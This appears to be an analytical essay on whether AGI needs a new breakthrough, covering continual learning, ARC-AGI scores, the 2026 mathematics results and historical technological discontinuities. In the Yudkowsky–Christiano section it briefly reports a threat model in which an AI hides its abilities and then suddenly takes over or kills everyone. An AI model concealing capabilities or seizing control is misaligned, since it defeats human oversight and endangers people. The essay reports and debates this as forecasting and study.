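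Byrnes may be right about where the learning would come from, but that alone would not establish B1. A retraining loop uses existing methods, so if one worked well enough, continual learning would not require a discovery. One commenter who had long believed that frozen models can't learn properly wrote that this view had made his predictions worse. He now leans towards thinking occasional retraining, perhaps on the model's own reasoning, will be enough.

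Experiments published in July 2026 suggest that the problem has several parts. Distillation, which trains a model on text that it or another model produced, accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Compressing the context made models more efficient but did little to improve their ability to learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best but was sensitive to noise in the rewards. No method did everything, which fits the view that a series of partial improvements is needed at least as well as the view that one discovery is missing.

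Nathan Lambert argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that AI can continue on its present course without continual learning in Patel's sense. He thinks today's systems already count as AGI. He expects someone to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks the solution will be a new type of AI.

### Why companies teach skills one by one

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel added an argument based on AI companies' purchases of practice environments, which teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, because they could pick up Excel when they needed it, as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades. Companies then paid experts to help write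 their knowledge into programs, and now pay them to write questions and sample answers.

The dilemma leaves out cost. Suppose a training environment for spreadsheets costs $500,000 and a million customers use the skill. If learning the same skill on the job took $20 of computing per customer, the total would be $20 million. A company whose model could already learn on the job would therefore still teach it spreadsheets in advance. A company that expected such learning to work in two years would do the same, because it could sell the skill in the meantime.

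Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, but replies that most jobs depend on local knowledge. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks, and nobody would pay for a separate training project for each one. In the cost example, it would be absurd to spend $500,000 on one laboratory's slides if a model could learn them for $20.

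This reply is persuasive about what AI can't yet do, but it weakens the original inference. Companies would teach models to use browsers and Excel in advance whether or not on-the-job learning was close, so the fact that they do is weak evidence about how close it is. Patel also argues that nobody needs a model that makes PowerPoint slides to automate AI research, so companies that teach such skills must expect models to remain poor learners. But the companies may just want the revenue. They also had a technical reason to buy more training of this kind, because it was working. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from training after the initial stage.

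A commenter under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that a large group of AI agents could take over the training projects. Agents at work would notice a missing skill, and others would build a practice environment for it and retrain the model. Even if the system needed a thousand times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it faster than one person learns. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't work for everything, since an army, for example, can't fight a thousand wars for practice.

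Another reader proposes a better test than company spending, which is to check whether models trained in more environments learn unfamiliar tasks faster without further training. If they do, teaching skills one by one may produce a general ability to learn. Otherwise, Patel's case becomes much stronger.

### Learning from few examples

Continual learning and learning from little data are separate problems. A system could update itself every night and still need a million examples to learn what a person learns from three. Chollet treats learning from little data as central because he defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. By that standard, we can infer little about a system's intelligence from a high score unless we know how much practice it took.

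Language models appear to use data inefficiently. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much language as a child encounters, allows at most 100 million words. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, at least a hundred thousand times as much. But Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who debated Benson-Tilsen in 2025, changed his mind about the importance of this gap when he read about the contest. Entrants matched GPT-2, a model from 2019, by changing the network's design and training repeatedly on the same text. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. The contest shows that developers can improve data efficiency with fairly ordinary engineering. However, GPT-2 wrote at roughly the level of a schoolchild, and nobody knows whether the same methods would produce an expert.

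Byrnes thinks the usual comparison between people and AI is misleading, because people often do things for which there are no examples. Ryan Greenblatt replies that we can still compare them where both learn from data, for example during their first weeks in a job.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet introduced the first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since every puzzle has its own rule, memorising old answers doesn't help much.

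ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires harder reasoning. Some puzzles combine several rules, some have a rule that changes with the context, and some use symbols whose meaning the examples define.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each completed level is scored by dividing the human number of actions by the system's and squaring the result, so a system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

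| Test | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3: 0%; GPT-4o: about 5% | An early o3: 75.7% to 87.5% (December 2024); Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Reasoning models: low single digits | GPT-5.2: just over half (December 2025); Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% (September 2026) |

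The first test lasted about five years before reasoning models beat it, and each later test lasted less time. On the first test, the early o3 needed 172 times as much computation for its higher score as for its lower one. By 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% on it for 52 cents a puzzle. Answers had become much cheaper, but this isn't quite the efficiency Chollet has in mind, because the score doesn't account for the data the model needed in training.

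In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the tests, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, records its earlier moves and carries out its actions. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, whereas the Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing what stays in the context. The foundation regards 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Because the scoring squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions, a system could get 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by failing some levels completely.

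A sceptic can point out that people bring their own memory to a new game, while OpenAI's engineers had to build one for Astra. The games are also short and have a definite way to win, and a model with frozen parameters carries nothing over from one game to the next, so even a perfect score doesn't demonstrate continual learning. A believer can reply that a customer gets the model and its memory features together, and that if engineers can close a 37-point gap with software, the gap didn't reflect a deep inability.

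The Standard figure alone is strong evidence against the claim that AI built on current methods can't work out unfamiliar rules. The best score rose from half a percent to 62.7% in less than six months. However, AI companies publish little about how their newest models work, so outsiders can't rule out that Astra contains a discovery. And although OpenAI announced that Astra saturates the test, the foundation that makes the test says it isn't calling Astra AGI.

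### A model of the physical world

LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks AI needs to predict how its actions will affect the world. An AI planning how to clear a table, for example, should expect a pushed glass to fall and break, but needn't predict where each splinter will land. He therefore favours systems that learn from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, instead of every pixel or word.

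One of his arguments is that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight alone as a leading language model gets from nearly all the text that developers can collect. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, which comes to about 10^14 bytes. The model's training text, at 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, is nearly the same amount, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it.

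But most visual input is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent as others, so a large stream of visual data can't be essential. Tests of physical common sense have also become weaker evidence for LeCun's view. Demski mentions HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday scene continues. Language models once lagged on it but now answer almost every question correctly.

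Robots offer better evidence for LeCun. Patel notes that people quickly learn to do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. Yet companies have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry, while a person who can already see and plan needs only a few hours with the controls. Current methods lack something here, but it could be the on-the-job learning Patel discusses just as easily as a model of the physical world. AI could also reach Karnofsky's wage threshold mostly through office work, so a gap that affects only robots might delay transformative AI without ruling it out.

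### Reasoning with symbols

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks generalise from similar examples, whereas reasoning often requires a rule that works for any values. Someone who understands long multiplication can apply it to numbers nobody has multiplied before. A network trained on examples may multiply short numbers well but make more mistakes as the numbers get longer. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* contrasts LeCun, who thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but not language models, with Marcus, who wants to combine deep learning with other methods, such as programs that manipulate symbols.

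A test by researchers at Apple seemed to support him. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 and ten need 1,023. The models solved small towers but failed completely on larger ones, even when the researchers gave them the procedure.

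Critics replied that the models had to write out every move. If each move has a 99.9% chance of being right, a list of 1,023 moves is entirely correct only 36% of the time. Some models could write a short program that printed the correct moves, which suggests that they had learned the procedure but couldn't write out every move without errors.

That reply partly supports Marcus. A model that writes and runs a program combines a neural network with exact symbolic rules, much as he recommended. But developers achieved this by connecting models to existing tools. If that is enough, Marcus was right about the weakness but B1 is still wrong, because no new discovery was needed. The weakness would support B1 only on tasks where the model must follow rules strictly and can't hand the work to a program, such as keeping a long legal argument consistent.

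### Forming new ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, distinguishes between copying an idea and arriving at it independently. A child forms the concept of a chair largely by herself and then learns the word for it. Reinventing a known theorem independently also counts, so the idea needn't be new to the world. He thinks language models can't arrive at ideas independently, and that strong minds depend on many algorithmic ideas that evolution produced and people haven't discovered.

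Benson-Tilsen also objects to the inference that AGI will follow because the list of solved tasks is growing. People who expect AGI soon often admit that AI does worse on truly novel tasks, but assume that the trend will extend to those tasks too. He asks what justifies that assumption.

Demski agreed in 2025 that models were weak at novel work. They could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, like an interactive textbook, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unfamiliar way. Their proofs of new theorems usually contained a step that assumed the conclusion. Newer versions still made such errors, but the errors were harder to spot.

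He nevertheless expected progress to continue, for several reasons. When training on human text stopped being enough, developers added human ratings of answers, and later added practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model that only imitates people is limited by what they write, but practice with checkable answers can take it further. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function could also sometimes write out the function's code, which none of the examples contained. Finally, if developers miss a weakness in one model, they can fix it in the next.

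Ruthenis explains the weakness differently. He thinks a language model picks the best fit from a store of templates for approaching problems, and that training adds longer and better templates. A person, in his view, builds an approach to fit the problem and can keep correcting it for as long as necessary. If he is right, reinforcement learning would extend the length of tasks that models can handle only a little at a time, at a steeply rising cost. METR's time horizons have since grown a lot, but companies also spent far more on training over the same period, so the growth doesn't refute his point about cost.

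He also predicted in early 2025 that models would not improve much in fields where success is hard to check, and this prediction has held up better. METR's results of November 2026 fit it, since AI did far better at software than at work that depends on judgement.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes thinks that most of these weaknesses have one cause, and his argument in a 2025 essay is the most complete case for B1. Set out as premises, it runs as follows:

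1. People carry out long and novel projects, such as building companies or flying to the moon, without any more intelligent being to guide them. Some learning algorithm can therefore do this.
2. That algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex, the outer part of the brain, is more or less a uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units, and its design has to fit into a small genome.
3. Nobody has discovered the algorithm. There are dozens of theories of how the cortex works, and the simulations built on them are only toys.
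4. Language models don't have it. Their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which limits them to roughly what people already know.
5. More computing power and more engineering won't supply it, so AGI will require a different paradigm.

The first premise is secure. To support the second, Byrnes adds that evolution had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet the same brain later invented farming, computers and rockets. It can't contain a special mechanism for each, because none of them existed on the African savannah. This is good evidence for a general ability to learn, but a compact design can still have many interacting parts.

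The argument depends most on premises 4 and 5, which Byrnes supports least. He says he won't argue in the essay for his belief that language models can't reach superintelligence, but he does give an example. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one together. A language model trained on text without grammar, he says, would never begin to produce it.

Greenblatt disputes several of the steps. He points out that language models also have a simple core, explainable in a guide of about 30 pages, but researchers still needed many years to get from it to current systems. The brain seems to him more complicated than a language model, and he expects a copy of only its simplest principles to work much less well. So even if premise 2 is true, getting from the core to the missing ability might still take a lot of work.

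Greenblatt also rejects the sharp distinction between imitation and other learning. He argues that developers can combine imitation with reinforcement learning in almost any paradigm, and could train a brain-like system on human text too. Byrnes answers that if Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A mechanism that made her repeat his words in similar situations would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replies that language models do more than repeat, since training on random software projects makes them better in many other settings. He adds that people also learn this way to some extent.

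Their clearest disagreement concerns an AI that has to run a restaurant. Byrnes expects supporters of language models to prepare it by collecting emails and files from successful restaurants or building a simulated one for practice, which human owners don't have to do. Greenblatt thinks this difference hardly matters if AI can do such preparation quickly and cheaply. He argues that people, too, would prepare more thoroughly if one person could learn a job and then pass the skill to thousands of copies. Byrnes agrees that the difference would hardly matter in that case, but he doubts that the preparation is always quick, cheap or even possible, since the necessary data may not exist.

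Greenblatt's argument is stronger for common jobs, where many businesses have left records. Byrnes's doubt is more serious for work that nobody has done before, and a superintelligence would have to do a lot of such work. But his fourth premise, that human knowledge is the natural limit for language models, has held up poorly. Models now practise on problems with checkable answers, and in mathematics they appear to have gone beyond what people had written.

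### Feats that sceptics named in advance

Some sceptics have said what AI would have to do to change their minds. In early 2025 Ruthenis said it would have to invent a new field of science, because he thought it could fake anything less by recombining what it had learned. One participant in the discussion asked whether people had founded any new field in the previous five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AGI soon, wanted an earlier sign, because there might be little time left to act once AI had founded a science.

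Ruthenis then proposed a more measurable test. An AI system would have to solve harder and harder research problems as it was given more time to think, with no apparent limit and nearly constant human supervision. Longer thinking would also have to help much more than running many copies in parallel, a condition meant to exclude systems that generate thousands of answers and pick the most common one. Success in mathematics alone wouldn't count unless the model's reasoning showed some strategy, because a program can produce candidate proofs and check them until one works.

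Byrnes wrote in 2025 that current AI was nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A commenter objected that very few people could do this either, so it made no sense as a definition of AGI. Byrnes replied that he meant it only as an obvious example of how much was left to achieve beyond answering the hardest exam questions.

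No AI system is publicly known to have founded a science or built such a company alone. We would expect this on either view, because these feats come so late that failing at them tells us little about whether AI is getting closer. Patel describes the opposite problem. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had thought. Feats named in advance are therefore less decisive than they seem, but naming them still prevents people from changing their standards unnoticed.

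### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics has come closest to testing whether AI can produce new ideas. On FrontierMath, GPT-6 Astra solved even the problem that no earlier AI had solved, but people already knew the answers to that test. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes 722 manuscripts with new results that OpenAI published in October 2026. The unreleased model that produced them was also behind the company's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

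According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the results include one about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, can't be zero. Another proves the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for only one class of shapes, and the proof did not follow the release's standard procedure.

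Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such a check would catch the kind of hidden error that Demski found in 2025. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and that the result is new and worth having. OpenAI warns of possible errors in the results without a Lean proof. Mathematicians will need far longer to review 722 manuscripts than the few days it took the news to spread.

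If a good share of the results hold up, they will refute the claim that AI can only repeat human mathematics. But Benson-Tilsen's objection could survive. In their debate, Demski suggested that a model might derive everything that follows from existing human knowledge, and pointed out that such a model could surpass all human experts without the kind of creativity Benson-Tilsen describes. It could produce a long list of new theorems in old fields. Better evidence of new ideas would be mathematicians adopting a definition or method from one of the manuscripts for their own problems, which could take years.

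### What researchers believe

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran the most widely cited survey on this question. Its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* reports that 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked in corporate research, so the people who build the largest models were a minority. Those who chose to answer also may not represent the field.

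The wording is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have taken "scaling up" to mean only bigger models and more text, while others may have included the reinforcement learning that produced most of the later gains. The report came out in March 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was new and few people outside the companies had seen what reinforcement learning could do. Since the question was about AGI, someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect current methods to automate most office work.

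Newer surveys are mainly about dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year is 2050, and the median for forecasters with excellent records is 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Late dates like these suggest that many of the experts see large obstacles, but they don't show whether the experts expect a discovery to remove them. The institute also thinks its median expert has been substantially underestimating progress.

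Opinions change quickly, too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how many experts went from doubting short timelines in 2025 to predicting an imminent explosion in AI capabilities in early 2026. Demski says he expects superintelligence in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen, but within years after talking to Kokotajlo. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions.

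A single question about scaling can't capture what people think, because their answers may differ for AGI and superintelligence. In 2025, Greenblatt estimated about a 65% chance that language models, including reinforcement learning, would reach AGI or at least fully automate AI research, assuming that AGI arrives before 2035. He gave only about a 30% chance to superintelligence built mainly by scaling up language models, and said he was confused about that figure. He thus considered B1 probably false for AGI before 2035 and probably true for superintelligence.

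## Whether a breakthrough would arrive in one step

Even if current methods lack a necessary ability, it need not arrive all at once. B2 is the claim that one discovery will immediately supply it, and B3 is the claim that we can't use benchmark trends to predict when this will happen. The history of technology offers evidence on both claims, because people have often kept records before and after a major discovery.

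### How often technologies have jumped

The most thorough study of past jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a small research group largely completed in 2020. The group measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of earlier progress. Five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. In general,

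*D* = (*y* − *y*₀)/*r* − *t*

Here *D* is the size of the discontinuity, *y* the new record, *y*₀ the previous one, *r* the earlier rate of progress and *t* the years between the two records. If the trend grows by a constant percentage each year, the same calculation works with the logarithms of the records.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, from 63 events. Only ten events caused a jump of at least a century that was also outside any reasonable reading of the earlier trend. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

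Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. This share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and estimated that about four of them (8% of the total) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives an average rate of 0.1% a year per trend, which would mean about a 2% chance of a jump in 20 years. Grace still concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. On average, the large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

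The study found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either of its AI trends, which covered chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition from 2010 to 2012. But ten years is a high threshold for a field that moves this fast. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, a jump of only two years' progress equals six doublings. That would take AI from 12-hour tasks to 768-hour tasks, or more than four months of full-time work, and AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity.

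### Jumps, bends and thresholds

A record can jump even when the technology behind it improves smoothly. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, which was roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. It couldn't, so aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. By 1919 their range had reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

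Without such a threshold, a new technology is more likely to speed up a trend than to make it jump. Suppose an old technology scores 100 and improves by 5% a year, while a new one scores 10 and improves by 50% a year. The new one catches up after about six and a half years. The best available score doesn't jump at that point, but it then grows by 50% a year instead of 5%.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress often coincide with sudden jumps. Grace found such changes in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are an example. The first of a new family of them, in 1986, was 26 years ahead of the trend in working temperature, and the second, a year later, was 140 years ahead. The record temperature then rose by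 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

AI Impacts also found that trends for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities, while the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had no large ones. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was some 400 years ahead of the trend, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

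This pattern counts against B2, because a discovery could produce a much higher test score without an equally sudden gain in usefulness. But nuclear weapons are a reason not to rely on the pattern too much. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, and they transformed warfare even though they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same explosive power.

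An earlier assessment, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, gives an economic reason why usefulness rises smoothly. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so its buyers would gain less than the hundredfold increase in usefulness suggests.

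AI Impacts also considered whether AGI would be an exception. If intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, finding it might bring all of AGI's abilities at once, but people have discovered many simple things and few caused a jump. Developers could copy the first AGI many times, but the copies would replace copies of a slightly worse system. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for an exception convincing and considered the question open. However, several of its replies rely on jumps being rare. It had verified only about five jumps of ten or more years' progress when it wrote them, and its later count weakens those replies.

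### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that change would be gradual because before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly less powerful one, which would already have transformed much of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would arrive suddenly, responded in an online discussion, transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

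Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between chimpanzees and people. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain machinery but less than 10% of our effect on the world. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like making stone tools and outwitting one another, and the brains that did this well turned out to be general enough to build a nuclear reactor. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change in design must be able to produce abilities in many fields at once.

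Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* translates this into AI's timescale. Apes took about 7 million years to evolve into humans, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history, which began in the 1950s, is about one year. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, admits the comparison is very forced.

Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a simple change could bring a huge gain that had long been available. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they take such gains as soon as they can. Alexander compares the chimpanzees to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Adding one would greatly increase its sales, but a company that cared about profit would have had one from the start.

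Yudkowsky objects that this explains why AI might develop differently from human brains but doesn't show that it will. He is right that the ape example proves such a step is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often engineers looking for useful improvements would come across one. Alexander ended up giving it little weight.

The second dispute is about inventions that worked only once they were complete. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but Yudkowsky points out that none of them was a machine that flew 80% slower, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He also mentions nuclear reactors, where the result depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the number is 0.999, the reactor can't sustain a chain reaction, and the neutron population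 falls to about 0.005% of its original size after 10,000 generations. In an almost identical design where the number is 1.001, the reaction sustains itself and the population grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations.

Christiano's reply relies mostly on competition. If some amount of money could train an AI powerful enough to take over the world, then six months earlier half that amount could probably have trained an AI able to radically change the world, and someone would have wanted the profit. When many companies look for improvements, they make each small one as soon as it is profitable, which leaves few large ones to make at once. A worse version is more likely to come first if it can earn money, so the argument is strongest for AI products and weaker for an ability that is worthless until it is nearly complete.

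The aeroplane partly supports both views. The Wright brothers crossed a real threshold with powered flight, but their invention was nearly useless for ocean travel until people had improved it for 16 years. Even the first nuclear explosion came more than six years after the discovery of fission. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* notes that producing enough uranium and plutonium was part of the technological progress, so the physics of the chain reaction explains only some of the suddenness.

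Yudkowsky has also argued that AI could pass quickly from average human ability to genius, because the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* compares this with Grace's data on games. Chess programs took about 50 years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. In Go, the best program of 1997 could beat an 11-year-old only with a large handicap in its favour. Go programs then improved fairly gradually for nearly two decades, but by September 2015 none had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

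### Where their predictions differed

Christiano stated his view as a testable prediction that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows about 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so people would have several years of obviously abnormal growth as a warning.

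Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought economic statistics would give no warning, partly because governments might keep useful AI, such as self-driving cars, out of use for years, and because an AI with dangerous plans might hide its abilities. His disagreement with Christiano was one of degree, since Christiano thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast transition. Neither doubling has happened, so this prediction remains untested.

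They also made a shorter-term forecast, estimating the chance that an AI could win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%, according to the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

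This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. His estimate was at least twice Christiano's, so someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour him by about two to one. The result also wasn't a jump. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Both forecasters had thought a gold medal unlikely, and AI reached that level by improving faster than expected. Two companies did so at the same time, as we would expect if competition makes it hard for one company to get far ahead.

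### Three changes of method in AI

AI has already had several changes that people call breakthroughs. The table shows roughly how long each took to go from the first paper to a large effect, though the dates depend on what counts as either.

| Change of method | Early publication | Large effect | Delay | Effect on measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | AlexNet, 2012 | Google Translate adopts neural networks, 2016 | 4 years | About 3 years ahead of a short trend |
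| Transformer | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years | At most a bend |
| Reasoning models | Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, 2022 | o1 and o3, 2024 | Nearly 3 years | A jump on one test, a bend in a broad index |

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. AlexNet made it famous by winning the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, a drop of 2.4 percentage points, and AlexNet lowered it to 16.4%. That 9.4-point drop equalled about four years of progress at the earlier rate, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend, though two earlier results are too few to establish a trend. Researchers had already trained networks of this type to read handwritten digits in 1989, so the idea took more than two decades to have a large effect.

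The transformer was less of a break from earlier work than it appears. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network weigh the relevance of each word to the others. Researchers introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, and "Attention Is All You Need" combined it with several other ideas in 2017. The best language models' error at predicting text shows no clear sudden drop when transformers arrived, though the rate of improvement may have changed. Epoch AI has estimated that the transformer accounts for about 23% of the algorithmic improvement in language models since its publication.

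Reasoning models are the strongest evidence for a jump. On the first ARC test, language models gained about 1.25 points a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, and then an early o3 gained about 70 points at once. By AI Impacts' method, that put o3 more than 50 years ahead of the trend. But low scores don't reflect progress that hasn't yet produced correct answers, and programs written specially for a contest on these puzzles had already passed 50%.

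Broader measures changed less abruptly. Epoch AI's index of capabilities began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1, so that release can't be the whole cause. The change was even more gradual inside OpenAI, because it already had a prototype in November 2023. So none of the three cases supports B2's claim of an immediate effect, though they do suggest that a new method can speed up all later progress.

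### Methods that work only at large scale

A new method may seem unimpressive at first because it needs more computing power than anyone has given it. In 2022, researchers reported that asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and often made smaller ones worse. A lab that had tested the technique only on small models might have dropped it.

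The transformer's advantage also grew with scale. During training it can process all the words of a passage at once, while the networks it replaced had to process them in order, so developers could use far more hardware. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Yudkowsky points out that many abilities seemed to appear in it together.

The need for scale slowed earlier methods, but it might not slow the next one. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models. Companies now have enormous data centres, so they could train a large version of a new design quickly. The delay between a new design and its effects might then be months instead of years, and outsiders could see something close to a sudden jump in capability.

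The change could be more abrupt if companies neglect alternatives to language models. Alexander thinks they won't risk much on alternatives while language models keep improving. An alternative might therefore stay small and poorly developed for years, then improve very fast once companies moved their money and staff to it. But extra computing power helps only if a shortage of it was holding the method back. A system that learns from months of work in an office or a laboratory would need that experience too, and data centres can't make clients reply or cells grow faster.

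### Adding a missing piece

In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence would come after zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer. If none is needed, B1 is false and present methods only need more work. If one is needed, B1 and the first half of B2 are true. If two are needed, a single discovery isn't enough.

A "transformer's worth" of progress is also a vague unit, and that much progress can accumulate without any single breakthrough. If the transformer accounts for 23% of algorithmic improvement since 2017, the other changes together contributed more than three times as much, and many of them were small. In an informal contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, entrants cut the training time fifteenfold with 21 separate innovations. However, such efficiency gains may never add up to an ability the system lacks entirely.

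The case for a jump is stronger if exactly one piece is missing. Current models already know far more than any person and work much faster. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky points out that our ancestors had no such advantages when they began to think in a general way, since they couldn't already write code or do exact arithmetic. If developers added the missing ability to a current model, the first AGI might be superhuman in most respects from the start.

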